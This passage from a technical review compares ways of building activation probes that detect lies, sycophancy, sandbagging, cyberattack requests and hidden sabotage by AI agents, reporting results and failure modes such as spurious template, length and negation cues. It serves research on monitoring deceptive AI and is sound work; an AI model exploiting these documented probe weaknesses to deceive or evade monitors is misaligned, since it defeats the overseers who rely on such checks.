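| PCA | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |
| Word counts, no activations | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

The difference of means and the trained probe were statistically indistinguishable, and which scored higher in the 9B model depended on the layer. Both did much better than the PCA-based methods. Wu and colleagues computed the top component from positive examples only, but found no significant difference when they added the negatives. Adding negatives brings the gap between the classes into the covariance, so if this doesn't help, the concept must account for little of the variance. The PCA-based methods also got considerably worse when only about 1% of the test examples were positive, as would typically be the case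 for a monitor.

GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive training examples and none of the negative ones, so authorship was a spurious feature in training. The test set's hard negatives, also written by GPT-4o-mini, partly reverse this cue. But the published averages combine them with ordinary negatives, which may hide differences in how much each estimator relied on authorship. It is also unclear how token scores were pooled, because the paper gives the highest score when describing the task and the mean when describing the results.

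The high score for word counts suggests that most of these concepts were easy to recognize from vocabulary. *AxBench* is therefore good evidence against using PCA without matched pairs, but it can't show whether the difference of means or logistic regression works better on new kinds of harm. The difference of means was again better for steering, scoring 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.098 for the trained probe.

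### When pooling matters more than the estimator

Some of the most realistic tests of probes used only one way of fitting the weights, so they can't show which way works best. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of pooling tokens in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained all the probes by gradient descent on about 8,000 synthetic texts and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The choice of pooling did matter. Attention, softmax weighting and a plain mean did best, while the last token did consistently badly, as it did for high-stakes conversations in the smaller model that Bajwa and Poesio used.

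The attention probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916, and the same design reached 0.887 in the 8B model. This is much better generalization than Wang and colleagues found, possibly in part because of the training data. McKenzie and colleagues varied the language, length, tone and style of their texts, and removed those that a word-count classifier could label from a few words. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse than the probe on the outside datasets.

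The probe still relied partly on individual words. It flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it once McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the datasets where it would be used improved the probe considerably.

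*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a harder problem, which is to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among ordinary questions about code and security. All the probes minimize the same logistic loss, so this study can't rank estimators either. Its training prompts were short, but some test prompts contained about 900,000 tokens, mostly ordinary code. The table shows error rates in percent:

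| Probe | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Weighted total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Attention (nonlinear) | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Attention within a sliding window (nonlinear) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The total counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

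The two linear probes have weights trained in the same way, but they combine token scores differently and have separate thresholds. One probe averages the scores over all tokens, which dilutes a short attack in a long prompt. A 900-token request among 900,000 tokens contributes 1,000 times less to the average than it would alone. The other probe uses a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and keeps the highest value reached. It therefore catches nearly all long attacks, but a few suspicious tokens are enough to trigger a false alarm. It flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the plain mean.

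The sliding window compromises between averaging and taking the maximum by averaging over ten tokens at a time and then taking the highest average. The nonlinear probes also transform each activation before pooling, so their lower total error doesn't come from pooling alone. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave a similar error of 2.4%, but took 22 times as much compute.

### From falsehoods to sabotage

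A probe trained on falsehoods can't directly judge an AI agent's action, because an action isn't a statement. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues addressed this in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) by appending a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and filling in the agent's answer. If the agent had just worked on a hidden task, "No" would be a lie. They scored each action by the difference between the probe's outputs for "Yes" and "No", which removes anything the transcript adds equally to both.

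Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the assistant's final response contains something it should know to be false. In nearly all of them, the evidence for the label is in the transcript or is common knowledge. They tested the probes on agents carrying out ordinary computer tasks. Some agents also had instructions to complete a hidden harmful task. There were 700 runs in the SHADE-Arena environment and 3,140 in BashArena.

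The linear probe was an ensemble of logistic regressions. It read one token at up to six layers and averaged the results. The study also tried an ensemble of small neural networks and two more complex designs that combine many tokens and layers. It did not include difference-of-means or LDA probes, so it tested whether a linear probe is enough, but not which linear estimator is best.

In SHADE-Arena, all four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. Kimi K3 was the exception, with 0.89 for the linear ensemble, 0.94 for the neural networks and 0.98 for the two complex designs. On politically motivated falsehoods, all four designs reached at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest, but the complex designs consistently did better when a model had changed its exam answer to match a hint.

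In the FIBS experiment, performance in SHADE-Arena also kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000. Every training set drew equally on all 28 sources, so the improvement came from more examples of each kind rather than new kinds of falsehood. By contrast, extra examples per dataset hardly helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments on true and false answers.

The best probes scored 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, slightly above the best language models that monitored the agents' actions as text, which scored 0.977 and 0.976. The comparison somewhat favours the probes because the text monitors had no access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the agent's activations could reflect its instructions to pursue the hidden task. But a probe that detected only those instructions wouldn't score perfectly, because actions taken before the sabotage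 began counted as negatives.

Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate using the test runs, so a deployed probe might have a higher rate. In BashArena, where runs were long, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid too many false alarms. Whoever deploys such a monitor may not know in advance which question to ask.

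## Controlled tests with misleading cues

When a probe fails on a new dataset, it is often hard to tell what it learned instead of the intended concept, because topic, format and wording all change at once. A controlled test separates one cue from the label, for example by giving the probe honest text that shares a feature with the lies it was trained on. Some of these tests also compare estimators on the same data.

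### A lie detector that fired on fiction

*Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* (Levy, 2024) tested whether a probe that detects lies also avoids false alarms when nobody is lying. Levy applied Zou and colleagues' method to Mistral-7B, using training pairs from Azaria and Mitchell's published set of true and false statements. PCA on the differences within pairs gave one direction per layer, and a small classifier weighted the layers.

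The detector easily distinguished responses to "Tell me a fact about the Eiffel Tower" from responses to "Tell me a lie about the Eiffel Tower". On a scale from 0 (dishonest) to 1 (honest), about three quarters of the tokens in lies scored below 0.1, and about three quarters of those in facts scored above 0.8. The detector also flagged the model's response when it invented ingredients for a nonexistent "Grinmoss Potion".

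The detector also fired on plenty of honest text, including science fiction stories and correct code for printing "do as i say" ten times. It fired much less on code for printing "hello world". It did not fire when the model worked out how much of 10 dollars remains after spending 3, but it did when the problem used "qubiots" instead of dollars. When Levy forced the model to answer "Do you like dogs?", the detector fired on "No" but not on "Yes".

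Levy suggests that the detector responds whenever the model is doing something other than recalling a familiar fact. Cheang, Chan and colleagues similarly argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall. If they are right, such a detector would also miss some false answers, because a model that relies on a misleading association processes it much like a real fact.

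These tests were small, with 20 prompts for fiction, and the results depended on the model. A detector built the same way for Phi-3-mini barely fired on fiction or code, but it also missed invented answers.

To stop the false alarms on fiction, Levy added stories to the training data as examples of honesty. Each lie appeared twice, once paired with a fact and once with the opening of a story that Mistral had written. PCA and the difference of means could no longer separate lies from facts. Lies differ far more in wording from stories than from facts, and in later layers PCA mainly separated lies from stories. Logistic regression separated lies from both facts and stories at layer 15 of 32, and the new detector no longer treated fiction as dishonest.

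The repair required both changes, because logistic regression trained on the original pairs still flagged fiction. The repaired detector still falsely flagged correct code and reasoning, including the same "do as i say" example, and it separated invented answers from real ones less clearly than before.

### Why the repair needed a different estimator

The same training data can improve one estimator and make another much worse. Suppose, for example, that an activation holds two numbers, each with independent noise of variance 1. The average activation is (0, 0) for facts, (1, 0) for lies and (0, 10) for stories. Only the first number separates lies from facts, while the second separates stories from both.

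With Levy's pairing, half of the honest examples are facts and half are stories, so the honest average is (0, 5). The difference of means is therefore

δ = (1, 0) − (0, 5) = (1, −5).

This probe gives the second number five times the weight of the first, although it contains only noise when the choice is between a lie and a fact. LDA reduces that weight because the second number varies so much among honest examples. Having half of them at 0 and half at 10 adds 25 to its variance in the honest class. Averaged over the two classes, its variance is 13.5, so the LDA direction is (1, −5/13.5), or (1, −0.37). The table shows the resulting AUROCs:

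| Probe | Direction | Lies against facts | Lies against stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, −5) | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Top component of paired differences | (1, −9.9) | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| LDA | (1, −0.37) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | About (1, −0.4) | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| First number alone | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Logistic regression ends up close to LDA because a small negative weight on the second number is enough to classify the stories confidently. The rest of the fitting can then improve the separation between lies and facts. A heavy penalty would remove this advantage by pulling the direction back towards δ.

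Levy's original detector gave high scores to stories, so real stories must resemble lies along the original direction. The example omits this resemblance. Moving the stories to (1, 10) adds it, but the AUROCs for separating lies from facts barely change, at 0.53 for the difference of means and 0.74 for LDA.

Levy did not test LDA. With so few examples, LDA would need shrinkage, but it would probably keep most of its benefit. If the other dimensions all have a variance near 1, shrinkage with α = 0.5 gives (1, −0.69) and an AUROC of 0.72. This calculation ignores errors in estimating δ and Σ.

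Different training data could also fix the difference of means. If half the lies were written in the style of a story, at (1, 10), the average lie would be (1, 5) and δ would be (1, 0). The difference of means needs a cue to be balanced across the two classes, while LDA and logistic regression can work with some imbalance if the cue varies within a class. If every honest example were a story, all the probes in the table except the last would rely mainly on the second number.

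### Negated statements

The detector's reaction to "No" is an example of a well-known weakness. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe and the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". According to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell's probe misclassified negated versions of its own training statements. That probe was a small neural network, so the failure isn't specific to linear probes.

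*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) introduced a two-dimensional truth subspace to explain such failures. In this subspace, the direction that separates true from false negated statements differs from the one for affirmative statements, so no probe trained only on affirmative statements can learn the right direction for both.

Their method therefore trains on both kinds of statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as fitting the truth direction by least squares and the direction for negation by logistic regression. The final score is a weighted sum of the scores along these two directions plus an offset, so the method is still a linear probe with a single direction w. Unlike ordinary logistic regression, it restricts w to the plane of the two fitted directions, so the last step sets only two weights and an offset. Bürger and colleagues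 report 94% accuracy both on simple factual statements and on lies that models told in more realistic scenarios.

Negation also caused errors in Mishra and colleagues' medical tests. Their logistic regression probe assigned a 0.000 probability of being correct to the correct statement "Bromocriptine is not likely to be the causative agent". They examined 32 of the probe's most confident errors on Llama-3-8B, eight in each writing style, and seven of the 32 were correct negated statements that the probe had rejected. Mishra and colleagues suggest balancing affirmative and negated answers in training, which should also help a difference-of-means probe.

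### Perfect transfer with a shared template

A misleading cue can also make a probe look much better than it is. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained logistic regression probes on honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct about 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two.

However, all the lies followed the same role-play template, which began "Let's play a fiction game", while all the honest answers followed short, direct questions. The subject changed between training and testing, but the template still revealed the label. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Truth probes usually work much better in some layers than in others, but a probe trained on geography had an AUROC of at least 0.965 on science at every layer, which fits that explanation.

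Nyoma then changed the method of eliciting lies from role-play to a bluffing game. To make activations from different models comparable, the probes in this test used each activation's similarities to 48 shared reference prompts. The average AUROC was 0.873 when only the elicitation method changed and 0.821 when the model changed too. These lower figures are a better guide to how well the probes generalize, but they may still be too high because both formats ask the model to mislead someone, and a probe could detect that request instead of the lie.

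Prompt length was another possible cue, since the prompts for lies were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, probes still transferred between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. The AUROC for transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, so this drop doesn't prove that the probe had relied on length.

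Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma proved in 2022 that a trained probe is likely to use other features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A probe may therefore use the template even if the activations also represent lying clearly. Suppose a lie has the activation (1, 1) and an honest answer has (−1, −1), where the first number is the concept and the second is a cue. The concept alone separates the two, with each at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Using both numbers equally increases that distance to 1.41, so a maximum-margin probe gives the cue as much weight as the concept. A difference-of-means probe has the same direction, so this example gives no reason to prefer it to the maximum-margin probe.

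### Truths and lies under the same prompt

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built a test in which the prompt can't give away the label. They chose 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered every question truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as the persona. In the main test, both answers follow the persona's prompt, and only the answer differs.

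Three further tests set the truth against a single cue:

- **Likelihood:** The prompt shows earlier rounds in which wrong answers earned points, so the model finds the correct answer much less likely than the wrong one.
- **Persona's belief:** The model plays someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 is 13, but it is free to disagree.
- **Compliance:** The correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it.

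An AUROC near 0 on one of these tests means that the probe ranks answers by the cue, or by something closely tied to it, instead of by truth. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Training data | Estimator | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
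| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | Logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | Logistic regression | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | Difference within one pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| DolusChat replies | Logistic regression | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | Logistic regression | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
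| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | Logistic regression | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when the truthful and dishonest answers share a prompt. The DolusChat probe's AUROC hardly changes. In its training data, truthful and dishonest replies follow the same prompt, so the probe could not have learned to use the prompt as a cue.

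The first two rows come closest to a comparison of estimators, because their training data are nearly identical. Neither estimator was consistently better. With the same persona prompt, PCA did much better than logistic regression in Llama (0.824 against 0.438), but logistic regression did better in Gemma 3 27B (0.613 against 0.201) and slightly better in Gemma 4 31B (0.607 against 0.547). The Llama probes also came from different layers, 34 for PCA and 22 for logistic regression.

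In the last two rows, the estimator and topics stay the same, but the rest of the training data changes. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, included both possible answers, and labelled the correct one honest. This raised the AUROC on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000. With the same persona prompt, the AUROC in Gemma 4 rose from 0.215 to 0.988, though that comparison also added a third topic.

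The new questions make up a third of the training data, so honesty goes against the instruction in a third of examples. In the earlier theoretical example of a clean cue that reverses, this share of counterexamples would raise AUROC on reversed data from 0.03 to 0.84 for LDA and from 0.50 to 0.82 for the difference of means. So the added questions would probably help a difference of means too, but von Klinski and colleagues tried them only with logistic regression.

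The choice of token also had a large effect. A probe trained on plain statements scored 0.628 on the answers with separate prompts when it used each statement's last token, and 0.900 when it used the marker at the end of the assistant's turn.

The perfect scores on the cue tests are weaker evidence than the persona results, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove those cues. The persona results were uneven, though. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, the new probe's AUROC was only 0.693 in Gemma 3. Other cues probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three cue tests, but only 0.171 when both answers shared the persona's prompt.

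### Changes of style in medical statements

Mishra and colleagues made a more direct comparison of estimators by training logistic regression and a difference of means on the same 400 medical facts in textbook style. They compared the two only on changes in writing style and did not report how the difference of means did on new specialties or other exams. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The probes used either the last token of the question or the first token of the answer:

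| Test style | Logistic regression, question token | Difference of means, question token | Logistic regression, answer token | Difference of means, answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.708 |
| Patient language | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Clinical notes | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.566 | 0.685 |
| Casual chat | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.598 | 0.653 |

Logistic regression does better on textbook prose. The difference of means does better in all four models on clinical notes, whose abbreviations and sentence fragments are furthest from the training style. For the question token, this lead is probably larger than the table shows, because the tests in unfamiliar styles include rewritten versions of the training facts. On new facts alone, the lead averages 0.070.

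Mishra and colleagues say the L2 penalty made logistic regression fit textbook style too closely. Theory suggests the opposite, since a heavier penalty would bring the probe closer to the difference of means. Their setting corresponds to a λ of only about 0.0006, and in some conditions nearly all of the probe's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which also suggests a light penalty. The test is worth repeating with a much heavier penalty.

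Changing the training data helped about as much as changing the estimator. Training logistic regression on a mix of all four styles raised its AUROC on clinical notes by an average of 0.079. The choice of layer also mattered. Logistic regression's average loss on the three new styles was 0.10 with the best layer for each style, but 0.16 when Mishra and colleagues picked the layer using only textbook data, as someone without examples of the new styles would have to do.

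Answer length could have inflated all of these scores. The language model that rewrote the statements tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, and word count alone had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten text. As a check on human writing, Mishra and colleagues used 84 questions that patients had posted online, with correct and wrong claims of almost equal length. Word count scored 0.51 on these claims, while the logistic regression probe scored 0.695 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 in Llama-3-8B. The probe must have detected something besides length in those two models, but it scored only 0.606 and 0.542 in the two smaller ones.

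The rewriting may also have made transfer between exams look easier. Rewriting only the Indian exam's questions did not improve the probe's AUROC of 0.561, but the AUROC rose to 0.727 when the language model that wrote the training data rewrote the answers as well. The rewritten answers had the same medical content but shared the training data's style, including a tendency for correct answers to be longer.

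## Experiments that keep the estimator and change the data or the subspace

In the two direct comparisons on deceptive answers, switching between the difference of means and logistic regression changed the average AUROC by 0.04 to 0.13. That range is useful for judging how much the other choices in building a probe matter. In 2026, several groups kept one estimator, nearly always logistic regression, and varied the training examples, the layer or the part of activation space that the probe could use.

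### The instructions in the training pairs

Many deception probes, including Bajwa and Poesio's, learn from true statements that follow either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* measured how much the wording of those prompts matters. The study trained 2,000 logistic regression probes on Gemma-2-9B with different prompts, facts, layers and token selections, and tested each on 150 answers from three deception datasets. It then repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained:

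| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the study varied each choice. For Gemma it tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so the layer's share doesn't reflect the early layers, where probes often fail. The study's 57 prompt pairs include controls about jokes and honest ignorance, which would add to the prompts' share if they were part of the experiment. The estimator has no share because every probe used logistic regression.

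The wording of the training prompts seems to change what the probe treats as deceptive. In one test, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, although its instructions favoured playing down problems. The probe trained with the default prompts flagged this answer as deceptive, but one trained with prompts about overt lies did not.

Better prompts helped only modestly when one probe had to cover all ten deception datasets. The default prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen on the 150 answers, gave 0.721. Choosing the best prompts separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest improvement, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on a test in which models under pressure contradict facts they know. The best prompts for that test described this kind of dishonesty.

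The 0.108 is an upper limit, because the study used the test labels to find the best probe for each dataset. As a check, it chose the best probe on half of a dataset and ranked all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between prompts are partly real. The study also generated examples of 16 known kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of the 16 but was among the best three in only 8. Knowing the kind of lie in advance helps, but it doesn't reliably identify the best prompts.

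### Text that the model wrote itself

In the pairs above, the researchers write the model's replies, so the probe is trained on text that the model might never produce. Al Zami and colleagues cite *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Nathalie Kirch and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that probes perform worse when trained on such text.

Their own results are consistent with this. They trained one logistic regression probe for Llama-3.3-70B on 550 prewritten examples and another on 3,285 lies and honest answers that Llama had produced itself. At the model's middle layer, the first probe had an average AUROC of 0.778 on five other datasets, and the second had 0.878. For Gemma-3-27B, the same change in training data raised the average from 0.783 to 0.858 at the middle layer, and from 0.512 to 0.802 at a much earlier layer.

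These training sets differ in more than authorship, since the set of Llama's own answers is six times larger and its lies arose in more varied situations. Training on it didn't always help, and the AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.686 on knowledge reports in which the lies and the honest denials have identical wording.

Training on more varied data also helps. Al Zami and colleagues' logistic regression averaged 0.732 when trained on one of six datasets and tested on the other five, and 0.850 when trained on five and tested on the sixth. Without the knowledge reports, the figures are 0.758 and 0.915. The estimator and the layer stayed the same, so the data alone account for the gain of 0.12 to 0.16, which is about as large as the largest difference between estimators in the head-to-head tests.

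### Probes that miss sycophantic lies

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes trained on one type of truth generalize to others. They collected true and false claims of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics (whether an action is wrong). In Llama-3.3-70B, logistic regression probes trained on any one type worked well on the others.

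The same probes almost completely failed on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One kind was sycophantic. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again with a note from an expert user who favoured a particular answer. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the one the model gave before seeing the note. The model agrees with the user in both the lies and the honest controls, so agreement alone can't distinguish them.

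In the other kind, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would then have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked obedience to the prompt would have 1. A result near 0.55 suggests that the probes respond to some of both. This is less worrying than the failure on sycophancy, because it isn't obvious that a lie detector should flag a true statement here.

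A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on any one of them. So one direction works for every kind of lie in the study, but training on only one kind doesn't find it. The test used new examples from the datasets the probe was trained on, so it doesn't show that the combined probe would catch a kind of lie missing from its training data. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds could still evade it.

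They also found more than one general direction. After training a probe on all the datasets, they removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each worked across all the datasets. After they removed these and other shared directions, a probe trained on one dataset could still learn that dataset but scored near chance on the others. A probe trained on a single dataset can freely mix shared directions with ones specific to that dataset, since both improve its training score.

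Sycophantic lies are harder to detect partly because of the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. In two Qwen models, the corresponding loss of similarity between probe directions appeared only with an L2 penalty 10,000 times heavier, so regularization can affect conclusions about the model as well as a probe's score.

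Unusually, Ying and colleagues compared the difference of means, LDA and logistic regression on transfer between types of truth before choosing one. They chose logistic regression with averaged tokens and a light penalty. This is some evidence for logistic regression, but they had already used it to pick the five layers for the comparison, which gave it an advantage. They also don't mention shrinkage for LDA, which had fewer training examples per type than the activations' 8,192 dimensions.

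### Why a weighted cosine tracks transfer

If two datasets produce similar probe directions, one might expect a probe to transfer between them. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide. It was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including definitions and facts, where the probe transferred with an AUROC of 0.99. They therefore weighted it by the covariance of the test data. With w for the old probe, w′ for a probe trained on the new dataset and S′ for the covariance of all the new activations, the weighted cosine is

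c = wᵀS′w′ / (√(wᵀS′w) √(w′ᵀS′w′)).

In a straight-line fit, this quantity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The ordinary and weighted cosines can have opposite signs. Suppose the first number in an activation has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But the second number varies too little to affect either probe's scores much, so the weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83. Real activations similarly have most of their variance in fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. Weights in the remaining dimensions are mostly noise, and they make probes look unrelated even when they rank the same texts in nearly the same order.

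The formula for c is in fact the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data, since wᵀS′w′ is the covariance of the scores and the square roots are their standard deviations. If the new probe is nearly perfect, it gives nearly the same score to every lie and nearly the same lower score to every honest answer. Its scores are then just another way of writing the labels, and c is the correlation between the old probe's scores and the labels. With equal numbers of lies and honest answers,

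c = d′ / √(d′² + 4),

where d′ is the old probe's separation on the new data. The same d′ determines the AUROC when the scores follow bell curves. Values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for c correspond to AUROCs of 0.50, 0.64, 0.79, 0.95 and 1.00, which is close to a straight line. Ying and colleagues left the explanation of this line to future work, but most of it follows from the definition.

The weighted cosine therefore can't be used to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of lie. Calculating it requires a second probe trained on that kind of lie, and anyone with the labels to train one can measure the first probe's AUROC directly. Al Zami and colleagues make the same point. The weighted cosine explained 82% of the variance in their transfer results, compared with 19% for the ordinary cosine, but the plain correlation between scores and labels explained 93%.

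The measure is still useful for interpreting other work. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Waiss Azizian and colleagues argued that truth directions from different tasks are nearly perpendicular, and found a correlation of only 0.59 between ordinary cosine similarity and transfer. Ying and colleagues blame cosine similarity for that result. If they are right, nearly perpendicular directions are weak evidence that a model represents truth differently in each task. But Azizian and colleagues also found that probes transferred poorly, which a better similarity measure wouldn't change.

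### Layers, questions and counting

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained logistic regression at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 8 of 32, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false statements of that kind almost perfectly, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. By the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data handled both.

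In the early layers, true and false statements differ more along a direction that reverses when the statement contains "not" than along one that ignores negation. At layer 7, the first direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the second for about 9%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the second accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues had found their two-dimensional truth subspace at layer 12, so the need for two dimensions may be specific to that stage of processing.

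A difference of means would probably reverse in the early layers too, because δ would contain the same negation-dependent part. Moving the probe to a later layer solves the problem without new data. This also explains why the choice of layer appears to matter so little in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, where the earliest Gemma layer was already about halfway through the model.

The text around a statement also had a large effect. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements inside the question "Is the following correct?" Probes trained on bare statements often did badly on the questions, especially for arithmetic. But when training and testing both used the question, probes trained on arithmetic separated true from false city statements almost perfectly, which they could not do with bare statements. Asking the question seems to make the models represent the two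 kinds of truth more similarly, although the tasks that benefited varied between model families.

Neither change helped with statements that require counting. A probe worked almost perfectly for "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" when the list had two cities, perhaps because the model only needs to check each one. With three or more cities, even a probe trained on that task dropped to an AUROC of about 0.75. Poulis and colleagues did not relate this drop to how often the model counts correctly. If the model hasn't worked out whether a statement is true, there may be no truth signal for any estimator to find.

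### Choosing principal components

Restricting a probe to a subspace of the activations can also keep it from learning features that don't transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained logistic regression on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested it on reports that conceal insider trading, on a second insider-trading set, and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They standardized the activations, ran PCA on the training data, and kept the top 100 components.

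They then looked for a small set of these components that transfers well. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset, and stopped when no addition improved it by more than 0.001. These labels determined only which components to keep, and the probe's weights still came entirely from the role-play data. On average, the search kept 15 components for insider-trading reports, 8 for the second insider-trading set and 14 for sandbagging.

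| How the probe was built | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

With the right components, a probe fitted to role-play did nearly as well as one fitted to the target data. The gains of 0.22 and 0.23 are larger than any average gap between difference of means and logistic regression in the head-to-head tests. On the second insider-trading set, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so selecting components could add little.

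Keeping the same number of highest-variance components worked only on that easier set and fell far behind the search on the other two. Choosing the components that the role-play probe weighted most was no better than using all the activations. Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the target worked for insider-trading reports but scored below chance on sandbagging.

The signs of those components probably explain the last result, which is surprising because they separate the target classes best. If uⱼ is the role-play probe's weight on component j and δ′ⱼ is the difference between the target class averages along it, the gap between the two classes' average scores is the sum of uⱼδ′ⱼ. A component that points towards lies in role-play but towards honesty in sandbagging reduces this gap, and reduces it more the better it separates the target classes. The search with target labels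 can drop such components, but ranking by weight size keeps them.

Selection should therefore also help LDA and the difference of means. The components are uncorrelated in the training data, so removing the harmful ones would not change the relative weights that either method gives the rest. Yoo and Skapars tested only logistic regression, so the size of the benefit for the other two is unknown.

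The search is impractical because anyone with enough target labels to run it could train a probe on them instead. To avoid using those labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples for each component. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should generalize. Nineteen components got a 6, the highest rating given, in each of two runs. These closed 78% of the gap to the search on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging.

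An AUROC of 0.662 on sandbagging is still poor, and the experiment covers only one model and one source of training data. But it shows that the role-play data contained a much better probe than the one logistic regression found, and that the size of a component's variance or weight isn't enough to find that better probe.

### Directions from role-play

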